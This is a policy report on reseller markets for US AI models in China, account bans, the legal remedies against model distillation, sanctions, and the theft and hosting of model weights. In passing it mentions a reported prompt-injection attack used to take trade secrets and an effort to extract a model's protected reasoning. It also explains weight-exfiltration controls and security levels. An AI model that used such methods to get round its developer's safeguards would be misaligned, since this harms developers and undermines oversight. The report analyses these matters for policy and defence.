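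Anthropic began requiring photo ID and selfie checks from some users in April 2026. Osawa wrote in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Claude had "quietly flourished in China" until then because businesses there got round the rules. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital IDs or student cards, according to its identity verification page. Users get several attempts, and the verification company Persona keeps the images, which Anthropic can view when reviewing an appeal. TechRadar reported that some users worried about how else their data might be used, though Anthropic says it won't train models on it.

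The checks seem to have changed the market more than they shrank it. IANS reported that by October resellers were setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or with Amazon's cloud service. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass checks in person, though her evidence comes from informal conversations and desk research. Something similar happened earlier with Worldcoin, a project that verifies people by scanning their irises, when traders sold scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. Someone who sells the use of their face this way may later find it linked to a fraudulent bank account.

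Limits on subscriptions target the cheap supply instead. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised developers to watch for accounts that use far more than their fee would suggest, and for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage. A programmer who subscribes and then works all weekend fits both descriptions. In February 2026 an Anthropic employee said that subscribers to Max, its most expensive personal plan, could use it with their own tools, but that anyone building a business on it should pay by the token. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported, however, that Anthropic had banned some paying customers. Google received similar complaints. In the forum thread *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, a customer describes losing access in a wave of bans on people who had connected their subscriptions to outside software.

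### People shut out by mistake

Anthropic (2025) reported that it closed 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 closures. In the second half of the year it closed 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 closures, according to No AI Lockout, a campaign that repeats the company's figures. These totals aren't limited to resellers or people in blocked countries.

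The appeal figures also don't establish an error rate, because more than 96% of closed accounts had no appeal in the second half of 2025. Anthropic reversed about 0.1% of closures, or 3.3% of those appealed. If the same 3.3% of the accounts that didn't appeal were legitimate, Anthropic would have closed about 47,000 accounts by mistake. The true figure could be lower, since someone with a legitimate account is more likely to appeal than a reseller with thousands of spares. It could also be higher, if Anthropic rejected valid appeals.

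A mistaken ban can stop a whole company working. In April 2026 Anthropic closed more than 60 accounts at Belo, a financial technology firm in Argentina, and cut staff off from their work, although Argentina is a supported country, according to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that the firm could appeal only through an online form, and that Anthropic later restored the accounts as an apparent false positive. OpenAI reported that a mass suspension of 5 July 2026 had been resolved, but a reply in the forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support* says that anyone still locked out probably needs an individual review. No public evidence connects either case with resale or a country restriction. People can usually still log in and export their data after Anthropic closes their personal Claude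 accounts.

### Bans or price

Lenhard found that people use the market mainly to buy cheap tokens, bypass geographic limits and distill models, according to a passage quoted on the link blog skybrian. Distillers are probably few, though they may buy a lot. It is harder to tell whether the other buyers would use transfer stations if the developers served China.

The prices in Zhang and colleagues' audit suggest that many buyers came for access rather than low prices. Seller A charged about seven times Google's own price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and exactly OpenAI's price for GPT-5, so its customers weren't saving money on either model. Willison's impression that the trade is mostly Chinese also supports this explanation. Claude costs just as much in India, where incomes are lower and Anthropic does business, so if price alone created such markets, India should have a large one too. Chainalysis'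 *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) found that payments from wallets it links to China rise in the days after a new American model comes out. That looks like people hurrying to try the model, though Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, says it can't confirm the cause.

Price also matters in this market. All three audited sellers offered DeepSeek's models, which anyone in China can buy directly from DeepSeek. Telegram channels sell discounted ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude subscriptions, according to Chongluadao (2026), a Vietnamese anti-fraud site that translated WIRED's reporting. All three developers serve Vietnam, but the channels don't show where the buyers live.

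The bans probably created most of the Chinese market for Claude, and the cheap supply then made it much bigger than it would have been if resellers had offered access without a discount. If Anthropic opened Claude to China, companies worried about their code would have good reason to leave the transfer stations. A student who pays 14 cents on the dollar would probably stay, as would anyone who wants to hide their identity from Anthropic.

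## DeepSeek and the legal remedies for a copied model

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI accused it of training on the output of OpenAI's models (Ticong, 2026, *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to ‘Steal American AI’*). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" (Just Security). *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) excerpts OpenAI's terms, which barred customers from using its output to develop competing models, so a lawsuit seemed possible. OpenAI didn't sue. In February 2026 it took the complaint to a House committee (Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). Anthropic also announced no lawsuit when it accused three Chinese laboratories later that month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies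 ripped it off*).

In Harvard Law Today's *DeepSeek, ChatGPT, and the global fight for technological supremacy*, legal scholar Tompros said that whether OpenAI had a case depended on how DeepSeek got ChatGPT's answers. He thought that sending ChatGPT a rapid stream of questions would not be espionage or trade-secret theft but might still give OpenAI a claim. DeepSeek could instead have downloaded collections of answers that other people had posted online, in which case it might never have accepted OpenAI's terms.

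A developer could bring five main legal claims. The table lists what the developer would have to prove for each, and whether the claim would apply to a laboratory that got the model's answers through a reseller.

| Claim | What the developer must prove | Does it reach a reseller's customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of terms | The laboratory accepted the terms and broke them, and the developer lost money as a result | Usually not, because the reseller accepted the terms |
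| Copyright | The developer owns a copyright in the answers, and the laboratory copied them | Yes, if there is a copyright |
| Trade secret | The information was valuable because it was secret, the developer guarded it, and the laboratory got it by improper means | Yes, if the laboratory knew or should have known how the reseller got it |
| Computer fraud | The laboratory got into a computer without permission and cost the owner at least $5,000 in a year | Perhaps, if it arranged the access |
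| Patent | The laboratory used a patented invention in the United States | Yes, but most of the work happens elsewhere |

### Breach of the terms of service

US courts generally enforce online terms if the customer had fair notice of them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes the scale that the federal appeals court for California uses. Clicking "I agree" forms a contract, merely visiting a site with terms behind a link somewhere does not, and a notice beside the sign-in button falls in between. Anthropic makes customers accept its terms when they open an account, so it should meet the notice requirement. ChatGPT relied on a notice at sign-in, and in October 2024 OpenAI still let people use one version without logging in.

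A harder problem is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law where both govern the same subject. Contracts fall under state law, while copyright is federal. Congress deliberately left some material without copyright so that anyone could copy it. A company whose terms forbid that copying in effect creates a private copyright.

Courts disagree about whether a contract can forbid copying when the company enforcing it doesn't own the copyright. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), the appeals court in Chicago held that a contract claim differs from a copyright claim because it requires an agreement, and many courts have followed that ruling. In 2022, the appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by Genius, a site where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service, but Genius didn't own the lyrics, and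 the court held that copyright law governs copying. Henderson and Lemley think distillation is almost exactly the same situation as the Genius case.

In 2024 a San Francisco judge went further in a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, a company that scraped public posts and sold them. Judge Alsup rejected the claims about scraping because X was trying to set up "its own private copyright system" over posts that belonged to its users. X had also accused Bright Data of interfering with its contracts, a claim a developer might bring against a laboratory that hires resellers. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and would probably sue in the same court, though other judges there don't have to follow the ruling.

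Terms that forbid competition may also fail because courts, which usually let a company choose its customers, are warier when it deals only with people who agree not to compete. In Lasercomb v. Reynolds, an appeals court ruled against a company whose software licence included a 99-year ban on competing. Henderson and Lemley add that such terms are hard to defend when the developers themselves trained on other people's text.

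These objections have less force when the copier used false accounts. LinkedIn fought for years to stop a company called hiQ from scraping its members' public profiles, and for a time a court barred it from blocking hiQ. But in 2022 a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, partly through contractors who used fake accounts, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. A rule against lying about who or where you are has little to do with copying, so copyright law is less likely to preempt it. Henderson and Lemley accept that an AI company can generally refuse access to anyone it likes. A developer that bans Chinese customers therefore has a stronger contract claim against a copier who evades the ban than it would if it only banned training on its output.

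Whichever term the copier broke, the developer has to put a figure on its loss. OpenAI would need to show how much business it lost to DeepSeek's model and how much of that model's ability came from the copied answers. Outside researchers haven't been able to work out that share for any Chinese laboratory. A court could order DeepSeek to hand over its training records, but China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. OpenAI would also have to hand over files of its own.

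### Copyright and patents

US copyright requires a human author. In January 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't supply enough human contribution, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*. Most of the answers a distiller collects therefore have no copyright owner. If a distiller did contribute enough to earn a copyright, the distiller would normally own it, because developers tend to give customers whatever rights exist in the output.

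Copyright probably protects the software that runs a model, but a distiller doesn't copy that software. Even if a court found that the model's answers were copyrighted, DeepSeek could plead fair use, as OpenAI did when authors and publishers sued it. Winston & Strawn's *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft?* points out that this puts OpenAI in an awkward position. So far copyright law has hurt the American developers far more than it has protected them. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in September 2025 to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated books, according to Lichtenberg.

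Patents look no more useful. Winston & Strawn's lawyers think OpenAI is unlikely to have patents that cover outputs alone. A patent on a training method would help only if the copier used the same method, and a copier that receives only text can train its model however it likes. It would probably do so outside the United States, where US patents generally don't apply.

### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

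US trade-secret law expressly allows reverse engineering, so anyone may buy a soft drink and analyse it to work out its secret formula. A company that distils another developer's model can argue that it did much the same by buying the model's answers and studying them. The answers are also hard to call secret when the developer sells them to millions of people.

A developer's best reply is that the law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and that using accounts in false names is misrepresentation. The developer could also cite Compulife v. Newman (2020), in which the defendants used a bot to collect more than 40 million life-insurance quotes from a public website. The appeals court in Atlanta held that this might be improper even though anyone could lawfully look up a single quote, because the bot had collected so much of the secret database behind the site. The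 comparison with distillation is imperfect because the defendants obtained a large part of the actual database, whereas a distiller obtains a different model that behaves somewhat like the original.

A developer has a stronger legal claim over a model's hidden reasoning than over its final answers, because developers take steps to keep that reasoning from customers. OpenAI says it disrupted an effort to extract "protected reasoning" and linked part of the effort to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If the copier tricked the model into revealing something its developer hides, it is harder to describe the copying as analysing a product on sale.

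In a similar case, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued the Canadian company Pathway Medical in February 2025 for breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets. According to an article from Rutgers University, it accused Pathway of taking the secrets through a "prompt injection attack", meaning instructions that trick a model into doing what its developer didn't intend. A ruling for OpenEvidence would help against such tricks but would apply less clearly to distillers, who mostly ask ordinary questions in bulk.

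### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, covers people who get into a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. In 2021 the Supreme Court read it narrowly in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for money. Because he was allowed to use the database, searching it for a bad purpose wasn't a crime under the Act. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who breaks the provider's rule against training competing models has breached a contract but hasn't violated the Act.

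False accounts again strengthen the developer's case, especially after a ban. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers California found that Power Ventures had broken the law by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A laboratory that returns under new names after Anthropic closes its accounts looks similar. Henderson and Lemley expect the law to offer limited help. Just Security, which favours sanctions over prosecution, suggests that because these campaigns use fraudulent credentials, a criminal charge under this law might fit them better than a trade-secret charge. But in a civil case, a developer could mostly recover only what it spent on investigating and repairing the intrusion, which would be tiny compared with the value of a copied skill.

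### Collecting from a company in China

A US court can hear a case only if the defendant has a connection to the United States. Thousands of accounts sending questions to an American company would probably be enough. Serving the papers is slow, because China doesn't accept them by post and routes them through its Ministry of Justice. A laboratory that ignored the case would lose by default, and the developer would then have to find assets to collect. It could collect from Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and which does business in America. DeepSeek seems to have few assets there.

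To enforce an American judgment in China, the developer would have to ask a Chinese court to recognise it. The two countries have no treaty on this, so Chinese courts decide on the basis of reciprocity, meaning whether the other country's courts would recognise Chinese judgments. In 2017 a court in Wuhan became the first in China to recognise an American commercial judgment, from Los Angeles, and a Shanghai court recognised another the following year. China's Supreme People's Court relaxed the reciprocity test in guidance at the end of 2021, but the guidance excludes judgments on intellectual property and unfair competition. An ordinary contract judgment may therefore be easier to enforce than one for trade-secret theft. A Chinese court may also refuse any part of an award well beyond the actual loss, and any court may refuse a judgment that offends public policy, which is a real risk in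 a dispute that both governments treat as political.

Arbitration would avoid some of this, because China has joined the New York Convention, under which its courts generally have to enforce foreign arbitral awards. But the defendant must have agreed to arbitrate. If the account was opened under a fake American identity, the developer would first have to prove that the laboratory was behind it.

### A Chinese court that protected a model

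A developer could also sue in China, where the law may protect models more strongly than American law does. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court reportedly ruled for Douyin, the Chinese sister company of TikTok, against a company called Yiruike. Both offered a video effect that turns a person into a comic-book character. The court found that Yiruike's app had used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model, and that Yiruike couldn't show it had developed them independently. The court treated Douyin's investment in the model as an interest protected by unfair-competition law, so the ruling didn't depend on copyright. Henderson and Lemley doubt that US copyright covers a model's weights, so parts of the same case might have been harder to win in California.

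The ruling suggests that Chinese law gives models some protection, but Yiruike had apparently taken the parameters themselves, which a distiller never sees. China's revised unfair-competition law, in force since October 2025, may come closer to covering distillation. It forbids a business to use fraud or get round technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. Using fake accounts to evade a country block seems to fit that wording, although a court would have to accept that a model's answers are the developer's data.

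OpenAI or Anthropic would face further difficulties suing in China. Neither offers its models in mainland China, so a defendant would surely question whether it had harmed any business of theirs there. Damages in China are also usually modest. The government has also defended distillation. At a July 2026 meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that it was a standard technique, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. So far, no developer seems to have tested that offer by suing.

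### Linwei Ding and Google's designs

American law works much better against an employee in California who takes documents. On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than two thousand confidential pages from Google's network to his personal cloud account. By early 2023 he was also running his own AI company in China, and he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

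The documents Ding took described Google's custom chips, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and a network card, but he took no model weights. Prosecutors could show that Google kept the documents secret, that Ding had access only because Google employed him, and that he moved the files himself. The espionage counts also required proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government or something it controlled. As evidence of that intent, the jury heard about his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China reach an "international level" of computing infrastructure. The maximum sentence is 10 years for each theft count and 15 for each espionage count.

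Ding had agreed to secrecy and lived where the FBI could arrest him. A DeepSeek researcher who collects Claude's answers from an office in Hangzhou has made no such agreement, and the FBI can't arrest him there. Prosecutors would also have to argue that the answers were secret. They could still indict the researcher, but China doesn't extradite its citizens.

### Sanctions that haven't come

Since lawsuits and prosecutions look unpromising, people who want a stronger response have turned to measures that don't need a court. The US Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, after which American suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled goods. The department needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens national security or foreign policy, but it wouldn't have to show that anyone owned the answers. A March 2026 article in Just Security proposed starting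 with the listing, then sanctioning the executives and resellers involved, and blocking the laboratories' property only if they continued copying. It warned that China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it had before.

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, issued a memo accusing entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. He promised to share information with American developers, work with them on defences and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but he imposed no penalty. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the State Department also told its diplomats that month to warn other governments, and sent a message to Beijing. The article also says that developers share less about distillers than they could because they aren't sure what antitrust law lets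 competitors tell each other.

The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill on the subject by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). As introduced, before the committee amended it, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify who had carried out "model extraction attacks" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). Officials would then decide whether to put those companies on the Entity List, and the president could freeze their property but would not have to.

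The bill's definitions would remove several of the obstacles a developer faces in court. Extraction would mean using a closed model's capabilities, without permission, to build or improve another model, where the user got round access controls, used false credentials or broke terms that forbid such training. The bill does not require a copyright or a trade secret. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the questions, coordination between accounts and any match with another model's development schedule, which is similar to the evidence Anthropic published in February. They would not have to test that inference at trial, so a wrongly accused company would have fewer protections than a defendant in a lawsuit.

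The bill also covers "fraudulent account network providers", foreign businesses that knowingly give people in China or Russia accounts that a developer's location rules would deny them. It exempts businesses that only help people reach the open internet, an exception that seems meant for VPNs. The definition doesn't mention distillation, so a transfer station would count even if all its customers were students wanting help with their code. If Congress passed this version, a private company's list of unsupported countries would help determine whom the US government may sanction.

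Congress hasn't passed the bill. The committee's supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to enact it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December congressional leaders cleared three China measures for the final defence bill, all concerning chips or the machines that make them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a separate bill from October that would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance on distillation, with no penalties.

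The threats escalated in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Kratsios accused the company of running a sophisticated internal platform to distill American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote at the time that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. By mid-October it still had not listed any for distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

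On 23 November the Commerce Department added Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, to the list, along with a cloud company called Megaspeed and five firms connected with Megaspeed. These were its first additions since October 2025. According to CNA, the case concerned Nvidia chips that Megaspeed may have diverted to China. It was unrelated to the copying of Claude. Alibaba called the listing an error and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. As of early December, there seems to have been no penalty for distillation.

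Diplomacy explains much of the delay. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that the White House had held back from listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with China. According to CNA, the administration also put off listing more than 100 other companies. A listing might not have changed much anyway. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and twenty months later three US agencies named it among the distillers.

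### How far weak law explains the bans

The developers' own defences have had more visible effects than any legal threat. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of stronger safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Those safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, though the company has said that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture. A developer can close an account in minutes without having to prove anything to a judge.

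Developers treat American rivals the same way. Nobody sued Elon Musk's xAI for distilling OpenAI's models after he admitted that it had trained on their output, although xAI is an American company that could pay substantial damages. When Anthropic objected in 2025 to how OpenAI was using Claude, it cut off OpenAI's access, WIRED reported. The difficulty of suing a Chinese company can't explain why these disputes stayed out of court. Doubts about the legal claims are a better explanation, along with developers' reluctance to argue in public that training on someone else's text is wrong.

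Weak legal remedies explain quite well why developers respond to copying by denying access, but not why they deny it by country. OpenAI had left China off its list of supported countries before anyone accused DeepSeek of copying, and it also excludes Cuba and North Korea, which have no AI laboratories of concern. OpenAI and Google face the same law as Anthropic, yet they sell to Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese groups and rely on monitoring and contract terms to prevent distillation. Something else must at least partly explain Anthropic's stricter rule, most obviously the security concerns it cites and its chief executive's views on China.

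The two explanations also overlap more than they seem to. A developer that bans Chinese companies can allege that a distiller lied to get access, which gives it a stronger claim under contract, trade-secret and computer-fraud law than copying alone would. If the House bill became law, the same lie could lead to sanctions. Stronger legal remedies would probably make country restrictions more useful to developers, who would then have little reason to drop them.

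## Theft of model weights and where weights may be kept

Someone who steals Claude's weights gets the model itself, whereas distillation produces an imitation trained on a huge number of Claude's answers. The thief needs to copy the files only once, and they probably total a few terabytes.

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without the developer's filters and account monitoring, which run on the developer's computers. The stolen model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but the thief can usually remove that training, as with an open-weight model. The developer has no account to close, and a later country restriction doesn't affect a copy running on a computer in Shanghai.

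A stolen model gets no updates, and serving it to millions of people takes a very large number of chips, which US export controls make hard for Chinese companies to buy. A thief could therefore run it for a hacking team far more easily than for a whole country. But the thief gets the token probabilities that customers never see, and can use them to distill the model efficiently into smaller ones that need fewer chips.

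### What thieves are known to have taken

Few cases of stolen weights are publicly known, as Reuters reported in October 2026. The best-documented ones are several years old and involve models that are weak by today's standards.

The clearest case of theft was at NovelAI, which sells AI story-writing and image generation. Intruders broke into its code repositories in October 2022, and its image model was soon circulating on file-sharing networks. The most famous case, Meta's LLaMA, was a leak. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted non-commercial terms. About a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan. Within weeks programmers had versions running on laptops, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop the copies from spreading. In January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch,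 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said it was a compressed version of one of the company's older models, leaked by an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer.

In the Mistral case, and probably in Meta's, the leaker had received the weights legitimately. Meta had screened its applicants, but one careless or disloyal recipient was enough for the weights to leak.

Other incidents are sometimes mistaken for weight theft. In early 2023 an intruder read messages on OpenAI's internal discussion forum and took details of the company's designs, but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. Linwei Ding took Google's chip and software designs. In April 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key that gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. According to The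 Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors took no weights, and Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip.

There is no public evidence that a government has stolen a leading developer's weights, but a spy agency would have every reason to run a stolen model quietly, and the developer might not notice the theft or might not disclose it. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 intrusion but not the public or the FBI, and the New York Times revealed it more than a year later. California's AI safety law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury.

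On 29 April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to ask whether each could "robustly secure" its weights against China, how many people had privileged access to them, and whether it would tell the government about a theft, according to *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). They requested answers by 26 May, but none of the companies seems to have published its reply. Representative Ro Khanna has written to five developers about the same danger. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July, former officials said that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (Defense One, 2026).

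The senators also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed, how many of them could reach the weights, and which roles were closed to them. They argued that Beijing puts pressure on Chinese citizens and ethnic Chinese people abroad, particularly those with family or money in China. A company that excluded these people would lose some of its best researchers, and an American who needed money could still steal the weights. RAND, a US research organisation, recommends cutting the number of people with access to the weights, which lowers the risk of theft under pressure from Beijing and of theft for money, without screening staff by nationality.

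### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the scale that most people now use to discuss the theft of weights. The scale has five levels of security, each defined by the attacker it should usually stop. The report also identifies 38 ways to attack a developer, from simple trickery to a military takeover, and estimates how likely different attackers are to succeed. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance.

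| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What such attackers might spend on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One hobbyist, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
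| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below RAND's level three. The Greek news site Protothema attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters couldn't verify them, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. RAND offered its levels as guidelines and no law requires any of them, though Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes level three as a required standard.

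A developer at level three should be able to repel a ransomware gang, a competitor's hired hackers and most disloyal employees, but it could not count on stopping a Chinese or Russian intelligence agency that had decided to get in. Judging by the table, a state could spend a hundred times the level-three budget on stealing a model and still spend less than the billions of dollars it cost to develop. The Israeli news site Ynet reported that Brianna Rosen, a former official at the US National Security Council, told the Financial Times that neither company fully met even level three, and that level three was itself well below what they would need against China.

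The ratings are anonymous, but they fit what Anthropic says about itself. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that the protections on its strongest models were designed to stop non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. They were not designed to stop states that can exploit previously unknown software flaws, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. RAND's third level is supposed to cover insiders, so that exclusion may be why Anthropic falls slightly below it. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company added in August that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar.

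Anthropic told the Financial Times that defending against advanced state attackers needed more investment and cooperation between government and industry. It also said it had delayed its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened limits on the computers its developers use. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the reported responses.

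### Slowing down a thief

Some of Anthropic's controls are common at careful companies, such as hardware keys for logging in and a list of approved software. Others are specific to model weights. A second employee has to approve requests for access, and cloud systems block writing the weights to storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter. Requests from unapproved networks fail even with a valid password.

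Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, and simple arithmetic shows why this helps. The time a thief needs is

time = size of the weights / permitted rate

A model with 2 trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, copying it takes more than 18 days, and somebody may notice in that time. Such a cap is practical because a model's answers are small. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes, so the weights are as large as nearly 700 million answers. However, a data centre that serves a large part of the world has to let out more traffic than a research cluster, which makes a slow theft easier to hide.

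According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic also admits that it expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes other routes to its models through stricter customer checks and defences against distillation. A laboratory that can rent a Claude account in Singapore has little reason to steal weights, but it has more reason if it keeps losing accounts and the answers it collects become less useful. Most distillers couldn't carry out such a theft, since transfer stations can't break into a developer's servers, but the Chinese state probably could.

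### Why the host country matters

Whether a server is in Oregon or Abu Dhabi matters mainly because of who can get physical access to it. People who can touch a machine can do more to it than people who can only reach it over a network. A host government can also order a raid or pressure a technician whose family lives nearby.

The number of copies matters too. RAND's first recommendation was to keep the weights on a small number of monitored systems. If each of n sites has an independent chance p of losing its copy in a year, the chance that at least one does is

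1 − (1 − p)^n

Assuming a made-up 1% chance of theft at each site, and that the sites are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 5% with five sites and 26% with thirty. Real sites aren't independent, because a flaw in software they all run would expose all of them. They also aren't equally secure. According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic said its job is getting harder partly because its computing is spread across providers whose security varies in maturity.

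The big developers still keep their weights in many places. Anthropic serves Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon says it copies each supplier's models into accounts run by its own staff in every region where it offers its Bedrock service. The developer therefore has to trust the cloud company's staff and buildings as well as its own.

RAND also recommends confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor, so that in principle even the machine's administrator can't read them. It protects less well against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue used such access, and equipment that cost under $1,000, to extract secret keys from protected processors. Until chip makers solve this, a developer worried about a host government has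 good reason to keep the weights out of that government's reach.

### What customers abroad lose

A request has to travel to wherever the weights are. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, so the round trip between Singapore and Virginia takes at least 0.16 seconds, and perhaps 0.25 in practice. A delay of 0.25 seconds hardly matters in a text chat, but it is noticeable in a spoken conversation, and an agent that makes 300 calls one after another would wait 75 seconds for the network.

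The law is usually a bigger obstacle than distance to using a model hosted abroad. A data-residency rule requires certain information, such as health or government records, to stay in a country. A hospital under such a rule can't send its records to a model abroad, so it needs a copy of the weights in its own country. If the developer won't put one there, the hospital can go without or run an open-weight model on its own machines. The open-weight model may serve an honest hospital well, but the developer has then lost the customer to a model it can't monitor.

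Keeping requests in one region can also raise prices and limit which models customers get by default. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged 10% more for requests that had to run in the United States, because it couldn't send them wherever it had spare computers. In January 2026, Microsoft switched Anthropic's models off by default for European customers of Copilot, because its promise to process European data in Europe didn't cover those models. Customers could still switch them on.

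Governments want more control than other customers, and some get it. In August 2025 Google began offering Gemini on machines in a customer's own building, which can run without an internet connection. It named Singaporean government agencies among the early users. Anthropic provides special Claude models to US agencies on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks. According to Anthropic's February report, the company doesn't monitor what they do with the models. It relies on the clearance instead of the monitoring used elsewhere, and few foreign customers could offer an American company a comparable assurance.

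Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that small and middle powers can't train leading models and should aim to control where models run instead. Two countries hold about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the strongest systems. A Kenyan ministry that wants a closed model hosted in Kenya therefore needs both chips and a foreign developer willing to send its valuable model weights there.

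### The export rule of January 2025

For four months, the US government planned to decide where the weights of some AI models could be kept. In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which put model weights under export control for the first time. The rule applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. It exempted open-weight models, and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, because there was little point in restricting capabilities that anyone could download.

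The same rule limited exports of advanced chips, and it sorted the world into three groups.

| Group | Who was in it | What it meant for controlled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Closest allies | 18 places, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Companies based there could generally receive them without a licence |
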